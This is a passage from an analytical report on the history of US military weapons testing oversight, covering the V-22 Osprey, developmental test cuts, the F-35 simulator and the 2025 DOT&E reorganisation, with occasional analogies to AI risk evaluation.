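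A programme official told Flight International that the trouble began at a descent rate of 1,600 feet a minute, twice the limit, and that tilting the rotors forward for two seconds was enough to escape. The exact rate depends on speed, weight and air density. The tests also showed that pilots' control movements inside the danger region delayed the loss of lift, rather than causing it as the earlier explanation had claimed. McCorkle had doubted in July 2000 that anyone could build a useful cockpit warning, but by 2003 the test office thought the Osprey's new one appeared to work.

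In a later report, also called *V-22 Osprey*, DOT&E noted that the conditions for vortex ring state were close to those predicted early in development. Engineers had therefore known roughly which conditions were hazardous, but not how the aircraft would behave in them or how a pilot could recover.

The Osprey went through a second operational trial in 2005. In its *BLRIP Executive Summaries*, which summarise the reports required before full production, DOT&E called the danger region "well defined and avoidable" and found the aircraft effective and suitable. It now averaged 1.4 flight hours between failures. That matched the requirement that applied in 2000, although the Pentagon had since lowered it to 0.9. According to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft* (2005), full-rate production was approved on 28 September 2005. This was almost five years later than planned.

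### What failed

The first failure was in the hazard testing. The programme controlled both the schedule and the developmental tests, and it cut tests to keep to the schedule. The panel held that major safety problems should be found before an operational trial, because the trial's crews are ordinary military pilots flying within limits that the developers have already cleared. At Marana, those pilots discovered such a problem in flight with 15 passengers aboard.

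Communication then failed in both directions. What the engineers did know about vortex ring state reached the crews as a misplaced warning. The panel also heard that the Navy's operational testers had a long-standing rule against telling the developers about any but the most serious problems during a trial. The developers could wait months to hear about failed parts. In February 2000, during the trial, an Osprey had a hydraulic failure similar to the one that later began the North Carolina accident. The pilot landed safely, and mechanics replaced the line and returned the aircraft to service. The panel took this as a sign that the programme gave such failures too little priority.

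Separation was partly to blame for the poor handover. A rule against sharing results may protect testers from pressure, but here it also kept safety information from the people who could use it. The panel described relations between the two groups of pilots as "less than cooperative". Separate test groups could have exchanged failure reports every week and still reached their own verdicts.

It is harder to blame separation for the cuts, because the Osprey programme was already late and short of reserves, which is enough to explain them. Merging the two kinds of testing under the same programme managers would have left them with the same reason to save time. A strong independent examiner at the end may still draw effort away from the work that should come before. The panel complained that Pentagon testing had become "largely a report card" for cutting or cancelling programmes, so that engineers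 no longer explored their designs enough. GAO likewise found that managers postponed difficult tests because a bad result could cost them money.

If AI risk evaluation corresponds to developmental testing, the Marana crash is a reason to finish it before real users try a model, and to tell the fitness testers plainly what nobody has examined. The Osprey's hazard threatened the people using it in ordinary service, so a realistic trial could expose it, though with terrible loss of life. The comparison is weaker here because caseworkers using a model to draft letters would probably never discover that it could break into a hospital's network. A fitness trial would not provide even a late check on that kind of danger.

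The independent office's November report was right about the most important points. It refused to call the aircraft suitable, though the Navy's testers had, and it expected pilots to make mistakes, whereas Amos relied on them to stay within the limits. Its safety analysis was less precise. The office marked 177 of the 724 failures it listed from the trial as having safety implications, but the Navy's safety manager connected only about 15 of those 177 to recorded hazards and found no new hazards. The office had also let the trial, which needed its approval, start before the descent tests were complete. Its verdict of "not suitable" helped to delay full production, but the Marines' first Osprey squadron kept flying until the December crash.

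## The other half of the division withers: developmental test oversight, 1990s to 2009

In June 1999, a few months before the Osprey began its operational trial, the Secretary of Defense abolished the headquarters office that oversaw developmental testing. Ten years later, four government employees and 20 contractors were doing what remained of its work. The operational test office, whose powers Congress had written into law, took over most of the abolished office's funding.

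### An office without a law

The developmental test office was older than the operational one. *What Happened to DT&E?* (Hutchison 2014), a history by a former principal deputy for developmental testing, traces it to 1971, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense created an office to oversee all of the department's testing. After Congress set up the operational test office in 1983, officials had to divide the work. They proposed to limit operational testing to field tests of production models and to treat every earlier test as developmental. The developmental office kept most of the testing, and for years it controlled more than 80 per cent of the headquarters money for testing.

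But the law did not give anyone at headquarters authority over developmental testing. The department could move, merge or close the developmental test office by its own decision, and it did all three. GAO and Hutchison record the main changes.

| Year | Where developmental test oversight sat |
|---|---|
| 1992 | In a test office whose director reported directly to the under secretary for acquisition |
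| 1994 | In a combined office for testing and systems engineering, the work of turning users' needs into technical requirements and a design |
| 1999 | Under the director for strategic and tactical systems, after the combined office closed |
| 2006 | Under a deputy director in a directorate for systems and software engineering |
| 2009 | Under a director of its own again, within defence research and engineering |

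The 1999 closure followed a proposal by Jacques Gansler, the under secretary for acquisition, and Philip Coyle, the director of the operational test office. They wrote that "serious testing with a view toward operations" should begin early in a programme, when flaws are cheaper to correct. Hutchison points out that they meant to achieve this by closing the office that oversaw early testing and strengthening the one that oversaw the final trials.

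Coyle's office received the test ranges and several budgets. Congress had barred it in 1987 from taking responsibility for developmental testing, so the remaining work stayed on the acquisition side at a lower level. Some of the remaining posts then disappeared because Congress had ordered the acquisition organisation to cut staff. The operational test office was outside that organisation. Coyle's office gained the most from the change, and about a year later, according to *Reorganization Pays Off*, he told reporters that it had "dramatically improved" the department's ability to deal with the declining state of testing.

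GAO's *Weapons Acquisition Reform* (2011) reports that developmental test staff fell from 120 to 150 people in an earlier organisation to 24 by June 2009, when the operational test office had about 250. The remaining staff were often generalists. They gradually lost access to test data, and senior officials no longer received thorough assessments of developmental results when they reviewed a weapon.

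### Why half the programmes were failing

In 2007 the under secretary for acquisition asked the Defense Science Board why so many weapons were doing badly in their initial operational tests. The Defense Science Board (2008) reported that about half of the programmes completing those tests since 2000 had not been rated both effective and suitable. Suitability was the more common problem, mainly because the weapons broke down too often. In 264 Navy operational tests between fiscal year 1999 and May 2007, testers found 85.6 per cent of programmes effective but only 67.4 per cent suitable. DiPetto (2008), in *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, put the suitability failure rate as high as 80 per cent for some types of equipment.

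The problem had grown worse since the 1980s. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) cites a Pentagon estimate that 41 per cent of operational tests of the largest programmes met their reliability requirements in 1985–90 and 20 per cent in 1996–2000, so most tests fell short even in the earlier period. Among the Army's largest programmes, a third met theirs between 1997 and 2006. The same report also gives a much lower failure rate, with only 30 per cent of the 170 systems that the operational test office had overseen since 1985 not having demonstrated the required reliability. The counts evidently use different measures, so the evidence for a decline is better than the evidence for any particular failure rate.

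The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Task Force on Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2008) reported as its main finding that programmes had largely stopped doing reliability-growth work over the previous 15 years. Reliability growth means testing a design from the start of development, finding out why it fails, correcting the cause and testing again. Engineers track progress by the mean time between failures, which is hours of operation divided by the number of failures.

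Suppose the army's new radio fails 20 times in 1,000 hours, or once every 50 hours on average. A weak connector causes ten of the failures, overheating causes five and a software fault causes two. The other three have no common cause. The engineers correct one fault after each round of testing, and not every correction works completely.

| Round of 1,000 hours | Failures | Mean time between failures | Correction made afterwards |
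|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 hours | A stronger connector prevents nine of its ten failures |
| 2 | 11 | 91 hours | Better cooling prevents four of the five heat failures |
| 3 | 7 | 143 hours | New software prevents both of its failures |
| 4 | 5 | 200 hours | |

Real results would vary more by chance, but the radio is now four times as reliable. Even if the engineers eliminated every fault they had identified, the three unexplained failures would remain, and the radio could not do better than about 333 hours. Engineers call this limit the growth potential. A poor basic design may have a growth potential below the requirement, in which case testing and repair cannot make it reliable enough.

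If the army requires 150 hours and skips this work, it sends a 50-hour radio into the operational trial. The trial will show that the radio is unreliable, but by then the design is largely settled and expensive to change. The board found that most programmes since the mid-1990s had relied on a final demonstration like this. Thirty-five years of experience had shown that such demonstrations did not produce acceptable reliability without earlier growth work.

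In Pentagon data from 1980 to 1988, programmes that used reliability growth raised their mean time between failures by an average factor of four. The method alone might not have made every later weapon four times as reliable, because programmes that adopted it may have had better managers or more money. The board itself added the condition "everything being equal". Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept growth testing, yet many still did badly in operational trials. The board blamed weak initial requirements, the loss of reliability specialists and a failure to correct the faults that testers reported.

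That last failure was common elsewhere. Developmental testers frequently found reliability problems, but programmes had no time or money to fix them and went into the operational trial anyway. The officials who certified a weapon as ready usually knew it might fail. In most such cases, more testing would only have confirmed what managers already knew.

The board therefore mainly advised making reliability work a contract requirement from the beginning, since "no amount of testing" could make up for a badly planned programme. It also wanted a single developmental test office at headquarters, with the power to approve test plans and a director reporting to the deputy under secretary for acquisition and technology. The department could have created this office without new legislation. Three of the 14 members voted against bringing the functions together.

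### The 2009 Act and the new office

Congress still passed the *Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009*, which became law on 22 May and established directors of developmental testing and systems engineering. The developmental test director was to advise the under secretary for acquisition, approve developmental test plans, monitor major programmes and report to Congress each year jointly with the systems engineering director. The developmental test office now had a basis in law, but it lacked the independence of its operational counterpart because its director was supervised by the under secretary, whose organisation was in charge of buying the weapons.

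The under secretary placed both offices one level lower, under the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The director argued that this would bring testers into a programme before it formally began, when they could still influence its plans. Most of the current and former officials GAO interviewed in 2010 opposed the move. Research and engineering mainly developed new technology, and these officials thought the offices should be closer to the people running weapons programmes. They also doubted that the leaders of research and engineering cared much about developmental testing. Installing a developmental test director took nine months, compared with three for a systems engineering director.

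The new office soon had more programmes than it could cover. In fiscal year 2010 it had 30 people for about 250 programmes, and 89 of those got no support. By 2011 it had an authorised staff of 63, but its head thought that was enough to cover only about half of the programmes properly. He concentrated on weapons already in development and gave little time to those that had not started, although the office had been put under research and engineering so that it could influence programmes early. GAO also heard that developmental test problems sometimes did not reach the agenda of the board that decided whether a weapon should proceed. In a later review, GAO was still uncertain whether developmental testing had enough resources.

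Advice from the two new offices had mixed results. The programme for the EA-18G, an electronic-warfare aircraft, delayed its operational test by six weeks to fix risks that the systems engineering director had identified. The Navy's testers then found the aircraft effective and suitable, though the operational test office again disagreed about suitability. The same director warned that the Global Hawk drone would probably fail its operational test and tried to help the programme plan its reliability work, but the programme received no money for reliability improvements.

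Orders from senior officials did not guarantee reliability work either. In July 2008 the under secretary told every programme to include reliability growth in its design and development, effective immediately. Nearly two years later, DOT&E's *State of Reliability* (2010) found that only 44 per cent of the programmes it reviewed had a reliability plan. In fiscal year 2011, nine of 15 systems missed their reliability thresholds. But large weapons take many years to develop, so those results are weak evidence of whether the 2009 Act worked.

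The office remained in research and engineering, which had its own under secretary by the time of the Defense Science Board's 2024 study.

### Did protecting one office starve the other?

Hutchison thinks it did. He argues that Congress and the department had concentrated on operational testing since 1970, and that programmes naturally responded by working towards the final trial. Developmental tests make up more than 80 per cent of the testing in a typical programme. Yet in fiscal year 2012 the Pentagon budgeted $15.8 million to oversee them and $60.4 million to oversee operational tests. Hutchison had helped lead the smaller office. The comparison is not quite fair, because the operational test office writes its own judgement of each weapon for Congress, which takes more staff than approving a plan, and neither sum includes what programmes spent on the tests themselves.

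The events of 1999 are better evidence for Hutchison's view. Senior officials deliberately broke up the developmental test office to strengthen the operational one, and the money moved with the work. Because the operational test office sat outside acquisition, it also avoided staff cuts that affected the developmental office.

Frank Kendall, then the acting under secretary for acquisition, gave the National Research Council a different explanation. Kendall blamed the acquisition reforms of the mid-1990s, when the Pentagon dropped many military standards, gave up much of its central oversight and cut staff severely. The reformers hoped that commercial practices would be cheaper. The Defense Science Board's account is similar, and its figures show how much expertise the department lost:

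- The Army's developmental test command went from 1,836 soldiers in 1991 to 61 in 2007, and from 5,610 civilian employees to 3,076. In the late 1990s the Army also made government developmental testing optional for each programme.
- The Air Force handed much of the work to manufacturers. It had produced about 200 developmental test reports a year in the 1980s, but produced only about 50 a year from the mid-1990s.
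- One centre that managed weapons purchases had 50 reliability engineers in 1997 and five in 2007.

Contracts became weaker too. Some did not give the government access to the manufacturer's test data. One major programme's initial contract contained no suitability requirements, and testers stopped its operational trial because the software crashed so often.

These losses would have done harm whether one official or two oversaw the two kinds of testing. They began before the headquarters office closed. The share of tests meeting reliability requirements had already fallen from 41 to 20 per cent by 1996–2000, so the closure in June 1999 can explain little of the drop. Kendall's explanation is also incomplete, because many of the weapons tested in those years must have been designed before the main reforms. Congress had already protected operational testing before the better results of 1985–90,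 so if that protection alone deprived developmental testing of resources, it did so slowly.

The Army is a rough comparison, because it combined its developmental and operational evaluators in 1996 and merged its two test commands in 1999. Its weapons still had poor reliability, which shows that a merger could not make up for the other losses. It does not show that separation is harmless, because many of the weapons were in development before the merger and the Army had made some of the deepest staff cuts. The Defense Science Board concluded that what government testers were allowed to do mattered more than how the services organized them.

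It is also doubtful that programmes neglected early work because they were preparing for the final trial. A manager anxious to pass would have fixed the faults that developmental testers had already found, but many went ahead without doing so. Failure had milder consequences than one might expect. The operational test office reported on 52 systems between 2006 and 2011. Half missed their reliability thresholds, and the Pentagon cancelled none of them.

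The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Hutchison's, that legal protection for operational testing left developmental oversight as the easier office to cut but did not cause most of the decline in reliability. Congress later blamed the Pentagon for the result. A summary on DefenceTalk of the 2009 Act says the Pentagon had eliminated the organisations and staff responsible for getting programmes right at the start. But Congress had itself ordered cuts to acquisition staff in four successive annual defence acts.

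If a government required only one kind of AI test by law, the other would likewise be easier to cut. The damage from cuts to risk evaluation would be harder to see. Poor developmental testing showed up in the Pentagon's operational trials because an unreliable radio breaks down in the field. But a month-long trial of an AI system for drafting letters would not reveal that the cyberattack evaluators had lost most of their staff.

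## Separate judges, shared facilities: test ranges, data and the F-35 simulator

The Pentagon's two test offices share one set of test ranges. The engineers who measure a fighter's radar and the squadron that tries it out in mock combat fly in the same airspace, against the same ground equipment and sometimes in the same aircraft. Separate heads and budgets protect each group's judgement, but both groups still depend on the shared ranges. Whoever controls the ranges can therefore affect both verdicts without supervising either group.

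### Who owns the ranges

The department calls its core test sites the Major Range and Test Facility Base. The armed services own and run most of them. The Navy, for example, tests aircraft at Patuxent River in Maryland, and the Air Force does so at Edwards in California. A headquarters body, the Test Resource Management Center, has overseen the system since about 2004. According to the Defense Science Board, it reviews what the department spends on these sites, examines proposals to expand, merge or close them, and draws up a strategic plan every four years. It also runs a central programme that invests in test facilities and another that develops new test technology.

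The centre took this work over from the operational test office. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also supervises the developmental test office. The under secretary therefore oversees both the developmental testers and the facilities that they and the operational testers need.

The better-documented problem is a shortage of money for construction. Weapons programmes pay for their own tests, but new buildings on the ranges have to compete for the military construction budget. In 2024 the board found about $6.5 billion of unfunded construction projects at the test sites. The sites had received an average of 0.75 per cent of military construction money since 2000, though their share had recently risen to about 1.5 per cent, or a little over $100 million a year. At $100 million a year, the backlog would take 65 years to clear, even if nobody added a project.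 The board thought that officials who rank construction projects often do not understand the risks of leaving the test sites out.

One way round the backlog is to do more testing on computers, which the board favoured as a supplement to live tests. But simulation is not always cheaper. The Navy used real explosions to test how the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford would withstand nearby blasts, and a study based on simulation would have cost about three times as much.

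Old equipment limits what testers can conclude, however independent they are. Gilmore (2016), then Director of the operational test office, described to a Senate committee five years of work to improve the ranges for the F-35 fighter's trials, where he wanted emitters that imitate modern enemy radars. The Secretary of Defense had decided in favour of a full test capability, but the Air Force's plans for connecting the emitters to its ranges still fell short. Gilmore considered the technical obstacles minor and blamed "cultural resistance to change". He warned that without the emitters, the F-35 would face only decades-old threats in trials.

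The trials eventually included realistic radar emulators, but only after the Director had spent years persuading a service that had other uses for its money. DOT&E reported that the programme moved 13 of its 16 emulators from a range in Nevada to one on the California coast for four trials in July 2020. In other cases, facilities remained inadequate. Schmidt (2024), a later Director, told a House subcommittee that the available electronic warfare facilities had significantly narrowed his office's assessment of a new self-protection system for the F-15.

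### Trials that no range could stage

The F-35 is a stealth fighter with versions for the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Navy. Its operational testers flew 89 missions in the open air and carried out 75 live weapon events. Another 64 missions required more and newer enemy aircraft, missiles and radars than any outdoor range could provide. DOT&E judged in 2020 that, short of war with a major power, those missions could be run only in a simulator. Another reason to test indoors, according to the Defense Science Board, is that foreign observers cannot watch.

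DOT&E's fiscal year 2021 account, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, divides the 64 trials into three kinds. Pilots would defend against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 would combine attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The law does not allow an operational test to rely on simulation alone, so these trials could complete the open-air flying but not replace it.

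The simulator is the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River. Pilots sit in cockpits surrounded by visual displays and fly against computer models of enemy forces. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, supplies "F-35 in a box", a digital copy of the aircraft that runs the real aircraft's flight software. Government teams from the Navy, the Air Force and the intelligence centres built most of the rest, and the government owns it. The F-35 programme office provided most of the money.

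This was the second attempt. Lockheed Martin had been building an earlier simulator for both the developmental and operational test teams. *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the operational test office's finding that after eight years of plans neither team had an adequate simulator. The office blamed poor management by the programme office and the contractor. By then the programme had spent $250 million, and Lockheed Martin was asking for much more.

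In 2015 the programme office gave the job to a government team and expected it to finish in 2017. The team underestimated how hard it would be to connect the many software models and prove them accurate. For the next six years the completion date slipped by almost a year each year. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021), the programme office concluded in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the aircraft and that testers could not use it until engineers had fixed it. Three outside research institutes reviewed the work and reported in May 2021 that it needed more money and more people. The open-air trials ended the following month, and the testers then waited more than two years for the simulator.

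### What the operational testers required

DOT&E would not approve the simulator trials until the services' operational test agencies had accredited the simulator and the head of the F-35 programme had certified that it was ready. Accrediting a simulator means accepting it as accurate enough for a stated purpose.

For accreditation, engineers reran real F-35 missions in the simulator and checked whether the results matched. Much of the flight data came from instruments that the services also use to run mock battles on outdoor ranges. These instruments track each aircraft, calculate in real time whether a simulated shot would have hit, and remove aircraft that were hit from the fight. Schmidt called their data essential to validating the simulator, so a shortage of instruments on the ranges also weakens simulator tests.

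Even with more flights, the services could not check the whole simulator against real data. They needed it because they could not stage the densest battles outdoors, so they have no real flights to compare with the simulated versions. They can check the parts, such as how far away the radar detects a target, and the smaller missions. For the largest missions, they have to trust that the simulation is accurate because its parts are.

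The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that the programme's executive committee finally accredited the simulator, with limitations, on 1 September 2023. The programme office certified it as ready although it still fell short of its requirements in 65 known ways, some of them in the model of the F-35 itself. DOT&E examined how the testers would work round these faults, judged that the tests would be adequate and approved them. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the pilots finished all 64 trials by 21 September.

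DOT&E sent its report to the Pentagon's leaders and Congress in February 2024, and the under secretary for acquisition approved full-rate production in March. The Pentagon had planned to make that decision in 2019. Defense One (2024) attributed the testing delay to technical problems with the simulator and to the COVID-19 pandemic.

The operational testers' power to withhold approval kept the programme from finishing its trials in a simulator that its own staff had found inaccurate. But DOT&E could not build the simulator or pay for it. The programme under test did both, and a programme in that position could delay its own examination by underfunding the work. The record points to bad estimates rather than intent, but the testers were delayed either way.

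The wait also did little to slow production. Manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the trials ended, all formally as part of low-rate production. So the delay harmed the programme less than the dates suggest, and the independent verdict was less useful when it came. DOT&E was still right to insist on the trials, because modern air defences were the main reason for buying the aircraft. The mistake was to start serious work on the simulator so late and to leave that work to the programme.

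An AI company that built the practice network for cyberattack evaluations of its own model would have similar control over the timing. However, the error to guard against would be a network that is too well defended, which makes a dangerous model look safe, rather than a simulated enemy that is too weak, which makes a poor aircraft look good.

### Who comes first once everyone wants the simulator

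The services are adding the F-22 and the F/A-18 to the Joint Simulation Environment, which once served only the F-35. They are also opening more sites and using it to train pilots. DOT&E, which had championed the simulator, describes it as an asset for testing other aircraft too. More users spread the cost, but they also compete for time and may want different things. Pilots can learn much from a simulator that is not accurate enough for a scored trial, and DOT&E was uneasy in 2020 when the programme office put the simulator under its training section.

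The rules for setting priorities were still changing in 2025, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*. Each new version of the aircraft's software needs a matching "F-35 in a box" and a fresh accreditation, and the next accreditation is not due until fiscal year 2027. The programme had contracted for only one version beyond those already on order for the next year, which DOT&E called unacceptable. Licensing problems with Lockheed Martin's model had slowed earlier updates. The government owns the building, the computers and the simulated battlefield, but it cannot test the current F-35 there without an up-to-date model of the aircraft from the manufacturer.

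### How integrated testing works

Integrated testing goes beyond sharing a range, and the Pentagon's 2020 instruction directs programmes to adopt it as early as they can. Defense Acquisition University's guidance page *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* reproduces the procedure. The programme manager sets up a working group that includes developmental and operational testers, users and intelligence staff. The group lists the upcoming decisions and the information each one requires. The developmental and operational testers then work out together which of that information a single test event can provide. They write separate plans for judging the results, with the developmental plan relating the data to technical requirements and the operational plan relating the same data to questions about the mission.

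In one night exercise with the army's new radio, the developmental testers could log battery temperature and signal strength while the operational testers recorded whether orders reached each platoon in time. The army would need one company of soldiers and one jamming team instead of two of each. If the battery failed in the cold, the engineers would learn of it while they could still change the design cheaply. Lower cost and earlier discovery of problems are the two main benefits expected under the instruction.

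Integrated testing does not replace the initial operational test that the law requires before full-rate production. For decisions the law does not cover, such as starting low-rate production, the instruction allows the operational testers to base their verdict on integrated data if the tests were good enough.

This arrangement poses risks to independence because the working group's chair is the chief developmental tester, who typically belongs to the programme office. The chair cannot write the operational testers' conclusions, but has some influence over what the group measures and therefore over what evaluators can assess.

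Operational testers can also end up doing developmental testing when a programme falls behind, as happened with the F-35. In February 2024 the operational test team stopped testing a new software version because it was unstable and had critical faults. The team resumed limited testing that October, then spent most of fiscal year 2025 helping the developers. Its pilots flew unfinished versions, described the faults and advised the contractor's programmers. The developers needed the help because most of their own aircraft had received newer computers, which could not run this software.

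The work was useful. The team filed 17 deficiency reports that year, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. But full operational trials did not begin until September 2025, and DOT&E still could not say whether the software was effective. The team will also have to judge software that it helped correct. DOT&E took no part in the programming advice and provides a second check on the team's verdict.

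### When both evaluators miss the same fault

A second evaluator is most useful when they catch what the first one missed. Shared data makes this less likely, and a simple calculation shows by how much. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any weapons programme.

Suppose each of two evaluators misses a fault with probability *p* = 0.2. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*², or 4 per cent. If they tend to miss the same faults, the probability that both miss it is

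*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when there is no connection and 1 when they always miss the same faults.

| Correlation *r* | Chance that both miss the fault | Reduction from adding the second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 percentage points |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 points |
| 0.75 | 16% | 4 points |
| 1 | 20% | None |

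One evaluator alone would miss 20 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, a second evaluator provides only half the protection that an uncorrelated one would.

Shared tests could produce a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, 100 of a system's 900 faults never appear in the shared events, perhaps because the range has no modern radar emulators. Both evaluators miss all of these, however careful they are. Each also overlooks one in ten of the remaining 800, independently of the other, and so misses 180 faults, or 20 per cent. Both miss the same eight of the 800, so with the other 100, 108 faults go unnoticed, or 12 per cent. A third evaluator studying the same data would catch at most those eight, but a new test under different conditions might reveal some of the 100.

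Pooling data also lets each evaluator see more events, so each should miss less. This example does not account for that. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, pooling would have to cut each evaluator's miss rate from 20 to about 7.4 per cent to match two unconnected evaluators who each miss 20 per cent. That is a large improvement, but not an absurd one if the alternative is two small, poorly equipped tests.

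Nobody has measured *r* for the Pentagon's testers. When the operational test office copied its reports from the services in the 1980s, *r* must have been close to 1 for those reports. Evaluators with the same data can still disagree, as the Navy's testers and DOT&E did when they drew opposite conclusions about the Osprey's suitability from the same trial. But they disagreed about how much weight to give breakdowns that everyone had seen. Independent judgement helps with that kind of dispute, but it can't reveal a fault that left no trace in the data. This is a good reason to keep a separate operational trial at the end, even after years of integrated testing.

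The calculation applies only to evaluators looking for the same fault. Developmental and operational testers often are, since both want to know whether the radio works. The cyberattack evaluators and the benefits office's caseworkers are looking for different faults, so they could share computers and logs without losing this kind of protection. Two bodies that both assessed cyberattack risk would lose some of that protection if they relied on the same test questions.

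### Who keeps the test data

The operational test office also depends on others for its records. It relies on a repository of digital test data managed under contract by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre that also supplies the office with analysts. After the Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025, GAO examined the effects for Congress. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June letter to congressional committees, GAO asked whether the department needed its own repository, as a matter to consider rather than a formal recommendation. It also asked whether the office needed more secure workspace for overseeing classified programmes.

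The institute does not build the weapons, so its role is less troubling than Lockheed Martin's control of the F-35 model. The danger is more practical, because an office that loses a contract or can no longer afford it could lose easy access to old results and to the people who understand them. Some of the material should also be in a government archive, since the 2020 instruction requires programmes under oversight to send their test reports and supporting data there.

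Government ownership would not settle who controls access. In 2024 the Defense Science Board urged the Test Resource Management Center to speed up work on a secure system that would carry data from contractors' tests through developmental and operational testing. Such a system could save both groups of testers from repeating work. But if the centre also ran the system, a body that answers to the same under secretary as the developmental test office would hold the operational testers' records. The Director's legal right to any record the office considers necessary would then matter more.

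## A merger rejected in 2024 and an office halved in 2025

In December 2021 Congress told the Pentagon to study whether one office should oversee developmental testing, operational testing and the test ranges. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the job to the Defense Science Board, which advised against a merger in August 2024. The operational test office stayed separate, but nine months later a new Secretary of Defense cut its civilian posts by two-thirds.

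### Three ways to organise the oversight

The board narrowed the possibilities to three.

| Option | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present division | Needs no new law. Operational judgement stays independent, and the structure reflects a real difference between the two jobs. | The operational test office is outside the organisation that coordinates new technology and joint missions. |
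| One director for both kinds of testing, reporting to the Secretary | Programmes get consistent guidance from one place. The Secretary gets one authoritative adviser on how mature a weapon is and how well it works. | Needs new law. Both kinds of tester lose their independent role, and developmental testers may lose their closeness to programmes. The gap with new technology remains. |
| Both kinds of testing, and the ranges, under research and engineering | Testing, facilities and new technology come together in one organisation. | Needs new law and ends independent operational testing. Developmental testers may again lose their closeness to programmes. |

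A joint mission links the equipment of several services. For example, an Air Force aircraft might find a target and a Navy ship fire at it. The board expected such missions to shape much of future testing, so it took the first option's disadvantage seriously. It was less worried about programmes receiving guidance from two offices, because the offices do different work. Only the third option would have created the single integrated office that Congress had described, since the second would have left the ranges where they were.

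The board valued the operational test office's independence from weapon buyers, but its main fear was that a merger would harm developmental testing. Developmental testers need programme staff to show them problems early. If the testers belonged to the organisation that would later grade the weapon, programme staff would have a reason to hide problems, and the board expected real collaboration to break down.

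This argument does not fully apply to AI. It assumes that one group of testers needs to be close to the builders while the other needs to be independent of them. AI risk evaluators need both, because they cannot study a model well without the company's help, and their verdict is not trustworthy if the company controls it.

The board relied mostly on judgement. Its task force held eleven meetings and heard from the services' test commands, laboratories and companies including Lockheed Martin and SpaceX. But its comparison of the three options gave no figures for cost, delay or missed faults under different structures. The board also did not use an obvious comparison, the Army's merger of its own test commands 25 years earlier.

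The only evidence the board offered was a strategy plan that the operational test office had issued in 2023. Two under secretaries and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force had endorsed the plan in writing, which the board took as a sign that separate offices could cooperate. The endorsements show that senior officials could agree on a plan, but not that testers working under it found more faults or finished sooner.

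The task force's executive secretary came from the developmental test office, and its government advisers came from both offices under review. They may have preferred to keep their own organisations intact. But Shyu commissioned the study, and her organisation would have gained the most from the third option, which the board rejected.

The board had some reason to be wary of another reorganisation. It reported that developmental test oversight had lost its statutory authority in 2018, when the department split its acquisition organisation in two, and had moved up a level again in 2022. It concluded that none of the changes it had examined was likely to make testing faster or more efficient. That conclusion doesn't address whether separate offices judge weapons better, which the board largely took for granted.

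### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signed a two-page memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025). He ordered the office to drop any function that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. The office would keep 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones, with no more than one senior executive. He gave it seven days to send dismissal notices to its other civilian staff, and gave the acquisition side of the Pentagon seven days to end all its contractor support. After 60 days the office could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

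Hegseth also put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run it. Quade replaced Raymond O'Toole, who had been acting director since January, according to Military Times.

Hegseth said he made the cut because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. In a press release, the Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its "statutory intent as an oversight body" and place more trust in the armed services. The services run the tests themselves, and even some defenders of the office thought it had grown too much. Frank Kendall, who had run Pentagon acquisition and later the Air Force, thought the office valuable but burdensome and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "scaling it back might make some sense" (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics,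 Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

The memorandum estimated savings of more than $300 million a year but gave no breakdown. DefenseScoop reported that Congress had approved nearly $350 million for operational testing in fiscal year 2025, so the estimate implied that the Pentagon could do without most of that money. Even at an assumed $250,000 each, 59 civilian posts would cost less than $15 million a year. The magazine put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200, and 200 of them at an assumed $500,000 each would add $100 million. On these rough figures, most of the savings would have to come from the office's other spending, such as test programmes and research.

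Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". He said their work included helping the services decide how many flight tests they needed and checking that the data supported the conclusions. William LaPlante, who ran acquisition under President Biden, also objected. His view carries particular weight because he had led the officials the office most often frustrates. LaPlante said that people who build or manage a weapon may not admit they tested it badly, and that the Air Force's own test centre may lack the influence to get faults fixed.

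The House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain the cuts and noted a growing need for independent tests of cyber and electronic warfare, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons would eventually waste far more money than the order saved the Pentagon. The history of testing offers examples of such waste, but nobody has calculated how much of it the office prevents in a typical year.

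Zacharias also speculated about the motive. He thought the administration wanted to field programmes such as the Golden Dome missile defence system quickly, and summed up the approach as "No testers, no failures". Hegseth did make speed a priority. In November 2025 he said that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops do face a risk while they wait years for a better weapon, but weaker testing can increase operational risk by letting weapons reach them with undetected faults.

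### What GAO found a year later

GAO reviewed the reorganisation for Congress between January and June 2026. It counted the office's authorised civilian positions before the order, just after it, and again the following January.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
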